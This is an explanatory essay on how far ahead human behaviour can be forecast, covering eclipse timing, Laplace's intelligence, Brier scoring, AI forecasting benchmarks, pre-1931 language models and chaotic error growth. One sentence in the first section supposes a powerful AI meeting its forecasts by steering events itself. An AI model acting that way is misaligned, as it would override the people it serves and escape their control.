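# Forecasting human behaviour and new existential risks a thousand years ahead: what a superintelligence could and could not foresee

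## What it means to forecast a thousand years ahead

Forecasting means stating how probable a defined future event or quantity is, in a form that someone can later check. Weather services forecast days ahead, and economists forecast quarters and years ahead. Forecasting much further ahead raises two questions. How far ahead could an AI much more capable than any human forecast what people will do? And does scientific and technological progress inevitably create catastrophic dangers that no one, not even such an AI, can anticipate?

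The AI in both questions is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work but is still subject to physical law, so it cannot measure with infinite precision. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give their imagined machine arbitrarily large memory and computing power, so that any limit they find also holds for weaker machines. They note that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance for two reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even unlimited intelligence would not do it well. They put some predictions about the human brain in the second group.

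The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the event it is about. A thousand-year horizon that starts in 2026 ends in 3026, roughly forty human generations later. How much anyone could foresee that far ahead depends heavily on the subject of the forecast.

### Four kinds of target

The actions of a specific individual are the hardest thing to forecast. Barring extraordinary medicine, nobody alive today will be alive in 3026. Each person who is alive then will exist only if some forty generations of particular couples meet and have particular children. A forecaster would have to predict all of those couples and children before predicting the person's choices.

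A single event, such as an election result or the outbreak of a war, often depends on only a few people and happens only once, so errors in forecasting it cannot cancel out.

Averages over many people are easier to forecast. In *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, Wells (1913) compared them to a cartload of sand: nobody can foretell where a particular grain will land, but the shape of the heap is easy to foretell. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had noticed the same regularity a century earlier. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a work of 1814, Laplace (1902) reports hearing at the Paris post office that the number of letters it discarded for defective addresses changed little from year to year. He also used the city's baptism registers for 1745 to 1784 to calculate odds of almost 4 to 1 that boys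 would outnumber girls among Paris births in every year for a century. The odds are not higher because a single year with more girls than boys would make the forecast wrong.

Wells saw that people differ from grains of sand because one person, such as Napoleon, can persuade others to follow him. He believed that the effects of such people average out in the long run, but he had no test of this. He conceded that if he was wrong, forecasters can only say what will follow if people do this or that. Averages are also reliable only while the activity they measure continues. The count of undeliverable letters, for example, stays steady only while people write letters, and they could stop within a thousand years.

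The final kind of target is a lasting constraint. No human being will be living more than about a thousand light years from Earth in 3026, because nothing that leaves now can travel faster than light. This forecast about human behaviour is nearly certain if relativity holds, and it doesn't require a superintelligence. Biological constraints, such as the need for food and sleep, are softer and last only as long as people keep roughly the bodies they have. Constraints are useful for ruling out outcomes, but they do little to show which of the remaining ones will happen.

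### An eclipse and a government

AstroPixels' *Phases of the Moon*, a set of astronomical tables, lists a total solar eclipse for 7 June 3026, with the new moon at 13:44 Universal Time.

What limits the timing is mostly the rotation of the Earth. Orbital calculations run on uniform time, whereas a clock on the ground follows the turning planet, and the planet turns unevenly. Astronomers call the accumulated gap between the two ΔT. In the AstroPixels tables for 3001 to 3100 it comes to between 1.19 and 1.43 hours. EclipseWise, a reference site on eclipses, gives a formula by P. J. Huber for the standard error of that gap, in seconds, when the target lies *N* years after 2005:

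σ = 365.25 × N × √[(N × Q / 3) × (1 + N / M)] / 1000

Here *Q*, 0.058 milliseconds squared per year, describes how erratically the length of the day varies, and *M* is the 2,500 years for which observations exist. For 3026, *N* is 1,021 and the error comes to about 1,970 seconds, or 33 minutes. The Earth turns 8.2 degrees in that time, so a typical error would shift the Moon's shadow at the equator some 900 kilometres east or west of its computed track. The date would not change, because 13:44 is far from midnight. Nor would the type of eclipse. Kumar (2026), in a data deposit of eclipses computed out to the year 17000, treats the Earth's rotation as affecting an eclipse's longitude but not its type.

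Huber's formula assumes that the causes at work over the past 2,500 years will continue for another thousand. EclipseWise introduces this assumption with the word "hopefully". Human-caused climate change is one reason to doubt it. *The increasingly dominant role of climate change on length of day variations* attributes the long-term trend of the past three millennia to the Moon's tides and the slow rebound of the Earth's crust after the last ice age. The paper projects that, under high emissions, climate change may be lengthening the day by 2.62 milliseconds per century by 2100, which is more than the Moon's contribution. If that rate held for ten centuries (a supposition for scale, not a projection), clocks would slip by about 80 minutes, more than twice Huber's standard error. Even the eclipse forecast therefore depends slightly on human behaviour, through its effect on the Earth's rotation,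 the part astronomers find hardest to predict.

Forecasting who will govern France a thousand years from now requires assuming that France will still exist, that somebody will govern it, and that governing will mean something like what it means today. Espenak and Meeus's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* maps all 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. Its shadow tracks for the 2990s are serious forecasts, but the modern political borders on the same maps are there only to help readers find their place.

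An eclipse involves three bodies and well-understood laws, and people's reactions to the forecast don't affect the Moon's motion. Astronomers can also run the calculation backwards and compare it with ancient records. For 500 BCE, EclipseWise gives a standard error of 431 seconds for ΔT, the difference between uniform time and time measured by the Earth's rotation. The method behind a thousand-year eclipse forecast can therefore be checked against records going back more than two thousand years. No method for forecasting French politics has a comparable record.

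### Laplace's intelligence

Laplace gave the classic argument that enough intelligence would close the gap between the two questions. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse these data. To it, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace meant this to include people, since he held that even the freest will cannot act without a determining motive.

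Laplace's intelligence needs the exact laws, unlimited power to calculate, and the exact state of the world at one moment, which in Newton's mechanics means velocities as well as the positions that Laplace mentions. A superintelligence would be far ahead of people on calculation and perhaps on the laws. Being smarter helps much less with measuring the exact state, because all instruments have finite precision and quantum uncertainty limits how precise they can ever be, as Heninger and Johnson note. How much that limit matters depends on how fast small errors grow, and in some systems they grow exponentially.

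In context, Laplace's passage stresses the limits of human knowledge, though writers often cite it as the high point of scientific overconfidence. It appears near the start of a book on probability, and Laplace added that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described. He thought people must therefore rely on probability, which reflects partly what they know and partly what they don't.

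In the same book, Laplace gives a warning that applies more directly to long forecasts. If a story passes through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, the chance that it arrives intact is (9/10)²⁰, or less than one in eight. Laplace extended the point to what he called the moral sciences, where each inference follows from the last only with some probability. If the chain of inferences is long enough, the conclusion is more likely to be wrong than right. A forecast that moves decade by decade across a thousand years has a hundred steps. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

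### Looking back from 1026

A rough test is to ask what a superintelligence in the year 1026, with access to every chronicle, ledger and measurement then in existence, could have forecast about 2026.

The total solar eclipse that NASA lists for 12 August 2026 would have been relatively easy for a good enough mind to forecast in 1026. The laws of motion already held, though nobody had written them down, and such a mind might have worked them out from the eclipse records of several civilisations. It could also have forecast that people would still marry, trade and fight over land, and that slightly more boys than girls would be born. With less confidence, it might have predicted that Christianity and Islam, both already old and widespread, would still have followers.

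Paper money is an in-between case. The Song government in China had begun issuing it only a couple of years before. A forecaster with the whole world's data would have had the concept and a working example, while one with only France's data would have had neither.

World population is a clear concept, but a forecaster in 1026 could not have predicted its size today by extrapolating. A few hundred million people were alive then, after a thousand years of slow growth, and no sensible extrapolation of that trend reaches more than eight billion. The extrapolation fails because the causes behind the trend changed, even though a total over so many people ought to be manageable to forecast.

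The king of France in 1026 was Robert II, the second of the Capetian line. His male-line descendants kept the throne until 1792, far longer than a cautious forecaster would have predicted. The elected president of 2026 would have been harder to foresee. Educated people in 1026 knew from Roman history that republics could exist, but a national vote of all adult citizens would have been a very strange possibility to list.

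Nobody in 1026 had a concept of vaccines, electricity grids, software or nuclear weapons, so forecasters could not even have asked how likely they were. A superintelligence might have invented the concepts, but only by working out much of the next nine centuries of physics and biology from records that contained no measurement of radioactivity and no description of a virus. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued that nobody can predict future knowledge in this way. If he was right, a superintelligence could not have done it even with better records.

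### Honest probabilities that carry little information

A forecaster who is unsure can still give a probability. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

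A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events they rate at 80% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Skill measures how much more accurate a forecast is than one that just states the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable past cases.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no skill, and gets an average score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. The second forecaster is also calibrated and, unlike the first, helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster's average score is 0.09, and one common way to express the skill is 1 − 0.09/0.21, or about 57%.

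Forecasts of human affairs tend to become less informative as the horizon grows, even when their probabilities are sound. A superintelligence asked about the government of France in 3026 could list a million mutually exclusive descriptions and be right to give each roughly one chance in a million, but the listener would learn almost nothing. Base rates help little, because historians can follow only a small number of states across a full thousand years, and those states shared much of the same history. No one can score the forecast before 3026, so a forecaster cannot learn from mistakes at that horizon.

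An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Wells gave examples in his lecture, including a mass of matter rushing in from space and a new pestilence, and admitted that there was no scientific reason to call them impossible. Those dangers were known, so someone could at least try to estimate their unknown probabilities. An unforeseen risk is a kind of danger that no one has yet described, as nuclear war was in 1026. A Brier score cannot measure the failure to foresee such a risk, because no one could have asked forecasters about it.

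Several things limit how far ahead human behaviour can be forecast. Small errors in the starting state can grow exponentially, there are few records of whole societies, people change course once they hear a forecast, and new knowledge changes what they can do. Human and AI forecasters have track records only over months and years, so how these limits combine over centuries remains a matter of argument. A powerful enough AI might avoid some of them by bringing about the future it had predicted, but it would then be controlling events rather than foreseeing them.

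## How accurate forecasts are today, and how accuracy falls with time

The forecasts with the best records are about events a few weeks or months ahead. Since the summer of 2026, AI systems have made these forecasts about as accurately as superforecasters, people with a proven record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Any claim about forecasting decades or centuries ahead has to start from how accurate forecasters are over months and how quickly their accuracy falls after that.

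### How an AI forecasting system works

Most of these systems are ordinary language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of one built by the startup FutureSearch. Alexander was curious about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections like the common cold. A forecast needs a question specific enough to score, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

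Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model with narrower tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. It reasoned that several things all had to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own roadmap put products at least five to seven years away, many people wouldn't bother with a daily nasal spray, and the United States doesn't count colds well enough to show that they had halved. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question's wording. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate, which can't be checked until 2040.

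The system built by Cassi AI, which led the main public benchmark in July 2026, works in a similar way. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for each. It fetches recent documents and discards those that are outdated or irrelevant. Several different models each make a forecast from the remaining documents, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

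Using several models helps for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose one model gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the two models average 0.53 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Averaging improves the score by 0.04 either way, which is the square of each forecast's distance from the mean. An averaged forecast therefore always beats the models' average score when they disagree, but it doesn't always beat the best model, and it doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

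The models' main advantage is how much research they can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, equates half an hour of a model's research with about a week of his own. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster thinks the models' judgment is generally worse than people's, but he now believes judgment matters less than he used to think, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do.

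### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a rolling test. Half its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction platforms, where a crowd has already estimated the probability of each outcome.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These results don't prove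 equality, because a test with little data can miss a real difference. The institute described them as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the scores must be statistically adjusted for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post that recomputes the scores from public data, explains how this works for market questions. The benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due from the forecaster's Brier score. A negative result means the forecaster was more accurate than the market.

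Thirty-nine superforecasters made their predictions once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. On those questions their Brier score was 0.0830, about 17% better than the market's 0.1003. That is a good result, but the comparison between the superforecasters and the market is based on only those 57 questions.

When they answer, forecasters also see the market price from ten days before the due date. Dominus therefore tested which entries did better than submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better after he corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with adjusted scores of −0.0220 and −0.0173.

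ForecastBench's own simple models did much better when they were given the market price. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Much of the apparent foresight on these questions therefore comes from the crowds of people, and by now bots, who set the price.

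Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* complains that improving machines are being compared with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and barely updated them. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. The company's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

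The company has a commercial interest, but the point about the old baseline is right, and the institute concedes it. The point about copying is a weaker defence of the humans, because the superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system performed as well as the market, while superforecasters put the September 2025 cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but raising a forecast from 92% to 100% on a single event improves a Brier score by less than 0.01.

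A fresh round with superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute has planned for autumn 2026, should settle some of this.

### Humans and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions in the same season, so the human baseline stays current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On the site's scale, where zero means a tie, the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

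On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup. Preseen's bot came third in spring and was fortieth at that point in the summer. Telling the Future calls these exhibition results, which seems fair. But together with Wilson's comparison, they make it hard to argue that the best people are still clearly ahead at this range.

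These results mostly cover short-range forecasts. The cup has a horizon of about four months. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years out, but the ones that have resolved are mostly the shortest. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting startup, told the Hindustan Times that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test that properly.

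### From sixty days to twenty-five years

The clearest measurement of how accuracy falls with time comes from human forecasters. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Accuracy fell with time for both groups, but superforecasters' talent let them forecast five times as far ahead with the same reliability.

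If a superintelligence had the same advantage over superforecasters that they have over regular forecasters, it would be as accurate at about four years as superforecasters are at 300 days. Getting from 300 days to a thousand years would take between four and five such jumps. This arithmetic only illustrates the scale, and there is little reason to expect the ratio to hold. Weather forecasts lose their value after about two weeks however good the forecaster is, and human affairs may have similar limits.

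Data on longer horizons are scarce, mainly because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reviewed old forecasts of ten years or more to learn how far such forecasts can be trusted, but found little usable evidence (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no measure of reliability. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources that could be used to check it gave substantially different figures. Forecasters hardly ever gave probabilities. Nobody had recorded what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time,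 so there was no way to tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Most exercises had no plan for checking the answers, which probably gave forecasters less reason to be careful. Where one method seemed to beat another, the studies were rarely designed to show why.

Some old forecasts were close. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. Both quantities change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast.

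The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of Muehlhauser's problems by designing his study in advance. From the late 1980s he asked experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answer options and horizons of 1 to 25 years. For example, he asked whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over ten years, and whether a certain state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within 25 years. Because the options were fixed, Tetlock could compare the experts' accuracy with that of random guessing.

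When Tetlock published in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. People often cite them as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance at five years. Muehlhauser checked the numbers and found that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect. Tetlock was more pessimistic about longer spans, writing that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits.

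The longer forecasts have since come due, and Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of them in 2023. The forecasts were mostly about things that change slowly and rarely. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. A later Astral Codex Ten post calls this study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in a field that has mostly tested short-term forecasts.

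The longest horizon at which anyone has seriously claimed skill on a prepared set of political questions is 25 years. That claim covers only one slow-moving subject, and skill there means forecasting better than other people, which is not quite the same as beating the base rate. For AI systems, the longest such horizon is only months. A thousand years is forty times the longest span in Tetlock's study.

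### The record of professional futurists

The best-known long-range forecasters have mostly been less accurate than Tetlock's experts, or at least more confident. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers widely and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes, but they were wrong that people would be able to hibernate for months and that nuclear explosives would be used in mining.

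Getting 45 out of 100 right at a range of 33 years might be impressive, but there is no way to know, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they thought of the same list. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to fault. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that called these innovations very likely. That is ambiguous, but they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds as high as 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were likelier than that. If they had put 90% on each, their Brier score would have been 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is much better, since lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

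Writers disagree about whether that is typical. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that futurists' records look fine, relying on a scoring of predictions made by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In reply, the programmer Dan Luu graded futurists from a Wikipedia list much more harshly, giving Ray Kurzweil 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. He thinks they failed because they applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew only superficially, and never reviewed their mistakes.

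Luu's percentages have the weakness Muehlhauser complained of, since they don't account for how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan scores 100% on Luu's count, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu also admits that he picked his successful forecasters from memory, so the contrast between good and bad methods is only suggestive. Still, he did not choose his sample of futurists to make them look bad, and none of them did well. Karnofsky's more optimistic reading depends on three writers who are famous partly because some of their predictions came true.

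### Why forecasters keep underestimating AI

Since about 2022, skilled forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI, expecting too little progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts both thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July of that year. The superforecasters, who had the better general record, were further off than the experts.

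Forecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. A February 2026 survey, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on that benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI probably matched the superforecasters five months later, which few people seem to have expected, though this falls short of a win and several respondents had warned that an early AI win on this benchmark wouldn't mean much. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, which a bot then won.

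Astral Codex Ten gives another example. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these mathematical problems. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The example holds only if the proof is correct, and the proof has not yet met the institute's rules, which require publication and then at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept it.

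Any one of these misses is compatible with good forecasting, since events with a 15% chance should happen 15% of the time. Some experts quoted by Astral Codex Ten suggest treating the misses as one large error rather than many separate ones, because progress on one AI task tends to come with progress on the others. If they are right, forecasters misjudged one trend between 2022 and 2026 and may well not repeat the mistake.

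Another possible explanation is that good forecasters' usual method can fail when the causes of events change. They usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little, and they usually beat people who reason from a big idea, as the poor record of Luu's futurists illustrates. In AI, though, the idea that more computing power would keep producing better models led to more accurate forecasts than base rates did. Base rates assume that the causes of past events will continue, but in AI those causes were changing, as they did for world population after 1026. The assumption is usually safe over a few months, but over a thousand years it is almost certain to fail somewhere.

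Surveys of AI experts are no steadier a guide. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), the median expert date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer but was still 2116. The two questions sound so alike that their answers shouldn't be 69 years apart. The report also notes that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against, so nobody can yet say which of these dates to trust.

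### A model that stops in 1930

Researchers may be able to test an AI's long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. They could train a model only on text written before some past date, ask it to forecast later events, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 wouldn't work, because its training data includes accounts of the Second World War.

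The largest attempt so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. To teach the model to converse without modern chat records, they used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period. Modern models then judged its answers and supplied practice conversations, which let in some present-day influence.

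To see how the future looked to talkie, they measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". A language model gives a probability to each next piece of text. Its surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so a piece with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprisal and a piece with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. Adding up the pieces and dividing by the length of the text gives a figure that can be compared between long and short descriptions:

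bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

A small difference in bits per byte corresponds to a large difference in probability. If one of two 100-byte sentences scores 0.1 bits per byte higher than the other, the model assigns it about a thousandth of the probability.

Talkie's average surprisal rises for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. There are two problems with reading this as foresight fading over thirty or forty years and then running out.

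One is leakage, in which modern facts slipped past the filter because libraries misdate books and later editions of old books carry new introductions and footnotes. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks make the 1930s and 1940s look less surprising than they should. Part of the steep climb in the 1950s may occur simply because the leaked facts run out.

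The other problem is that surprisal measures how likely a particular string of words is, including its names, vocabulary and style, rather than how likely an event is. A model could have given an 80% chance that some country would put a satellite in orbit by 1960 and still have given the word "Sputnik" a very low probability. It could also assign low surprisal to a routine sentence about an election result after giving the other candidate better odds of winning. A Brier score needs a probability for a defined event, so it can't be calculated from a surprisal curve. The plateau is also ambiguous, because it might only mean that the wording of news from 1970 and from 2010 is equally unfamiliar by the standards of 1930.

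Talkie's own answers about the future don't inspire much confidence. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it rated a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it listed possible flashpoints between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. For 2026 it described a Europe of a billion people and steamships travelling between London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already made the crossing in about five. A plausible explanation is that much of its training text was written well before 1930.

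Later work has improved the measurement more than the forecasting. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more strictly filtered text that ends in 1913. They measured surprisal on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprisal rose after the cutoff dates for the historical models, but stayed roughly flat across the whole period for Llama 3.1, a modern model used as a control. The rise therefore comes from what is missing from the historical models' training data, not from later events being harder to describe. The test still doesn't show what probability any of the models would have given those events beforehand.

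Such models may also not represent their period accurately. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing between 1831 and 1930 and found none fully persuasive yet. In finance, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses models with strict cutoff dates for a more modest purpose, which is to set a lower limit on how predictable a target was. That limit is what the model can predict without leaked knowledge.

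Levine and colleagues plan to test how forecasting improves with a model's size and declines at longer horizons. A proper test would take a model trained on no text written after 1930, ask it dated questions, such as whether Britain and Germany would be at war by 1940, and score its probabilities. It could cover 95 years in an afternoon. The questions would need care, because anyone who writes them today knows which ones turned out to matter, and merely asking about Britain and Germany gives the model a hint. The results would also come from only one course of history. Hundreds of questions about the Cold War, for example, would all depend on how the Second World War ended, and a model that guessed that outcome correctly could look much better at forecasting than it was.

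## Chaos and the growth of small errors

Weather forecasts become useless after about two weeks, while astronomers can forecast an eclipse a thousand years ahead. Both rest on well-understood physics, but small errors grow much faster in the atmosphere than in the solar system. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially, so even a forecaster who knows the laws perfectly can predict the system only for a limited time.

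### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error *d*. In a chaotic system, the error after a time *t* is roughly

error = d × e^(kt)

Here *k* is the Lyapunov exponent, which describes how quickly two nearly identical starting states move apart. Its inverse, 1/*k*, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. If *D* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays usable until

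T = (1/k) × ln(D/d)

According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), the mathematician James Lighthill named this time the "horizon of predictability" in 1986, while apologising that his field had misled the public about how predictable Newton's laws make the world.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same 2.3 Lyapunov times.

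The Lyapunov time therefore matters far more than the quality of the instruments. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that their Lyapunov time is about five million years. Over a thousand years, chaos enlarges an error in their positions by about 0.02%. By contrast, errors in large weather patterns double in about a day. At that rate, forecasting the weather on a particular day in 3026 would require dividing today's measurement errors by a number with about 110,000 digits.

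### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The research group AI Impacts calculated how far ahead one could predict the ball's path in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between them. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no energy when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks.

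Two parallel paths for the ball, a tiny distance *d* apart, hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface differs in direction by at least *d*/*R* radians. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* × *d* apart, which is 5*d*.

So each bounce multiplies the error by about five. If the player starts with an error of one atom's width, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one path hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it.

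A millionfold better measurement would let the player predict ln(10⁶)/ln(5), or about 8.6, more bounces. To predict 100 bounces, the player would have to know the starting position to within a few times 10⁻⁷² metres. That is far smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which physicists doubt that distance has its usual meaning.

More intelligence doesn't help much because the calculation is already easy. Anyone with a ruler and compass could draw the ball's path if they knew exactly where it started. A superintelligence could reduce *d* by building better cameras and smoother disks, but more intelligence wouldn't change the factor of five, which comes from the size and spacing of the disks.

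AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows, but the limit for something as heavy as a pinball is much finer. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be known. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the smallest possible error at the first bounce is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The formula then gives about 22 predictable bounces instead of 12, so making the starting error ten million times smaller less than doubles the horizon.

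A forecast made with quantum mechanics has the same limit. It treats the ball as a wave packet, a small region in which the ball is likely to be found. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path, but the packet widens as fast as the ordinary error grew, until it covers the whole table. The theory then gives a probability for each place the ball might be, and no known method does better.

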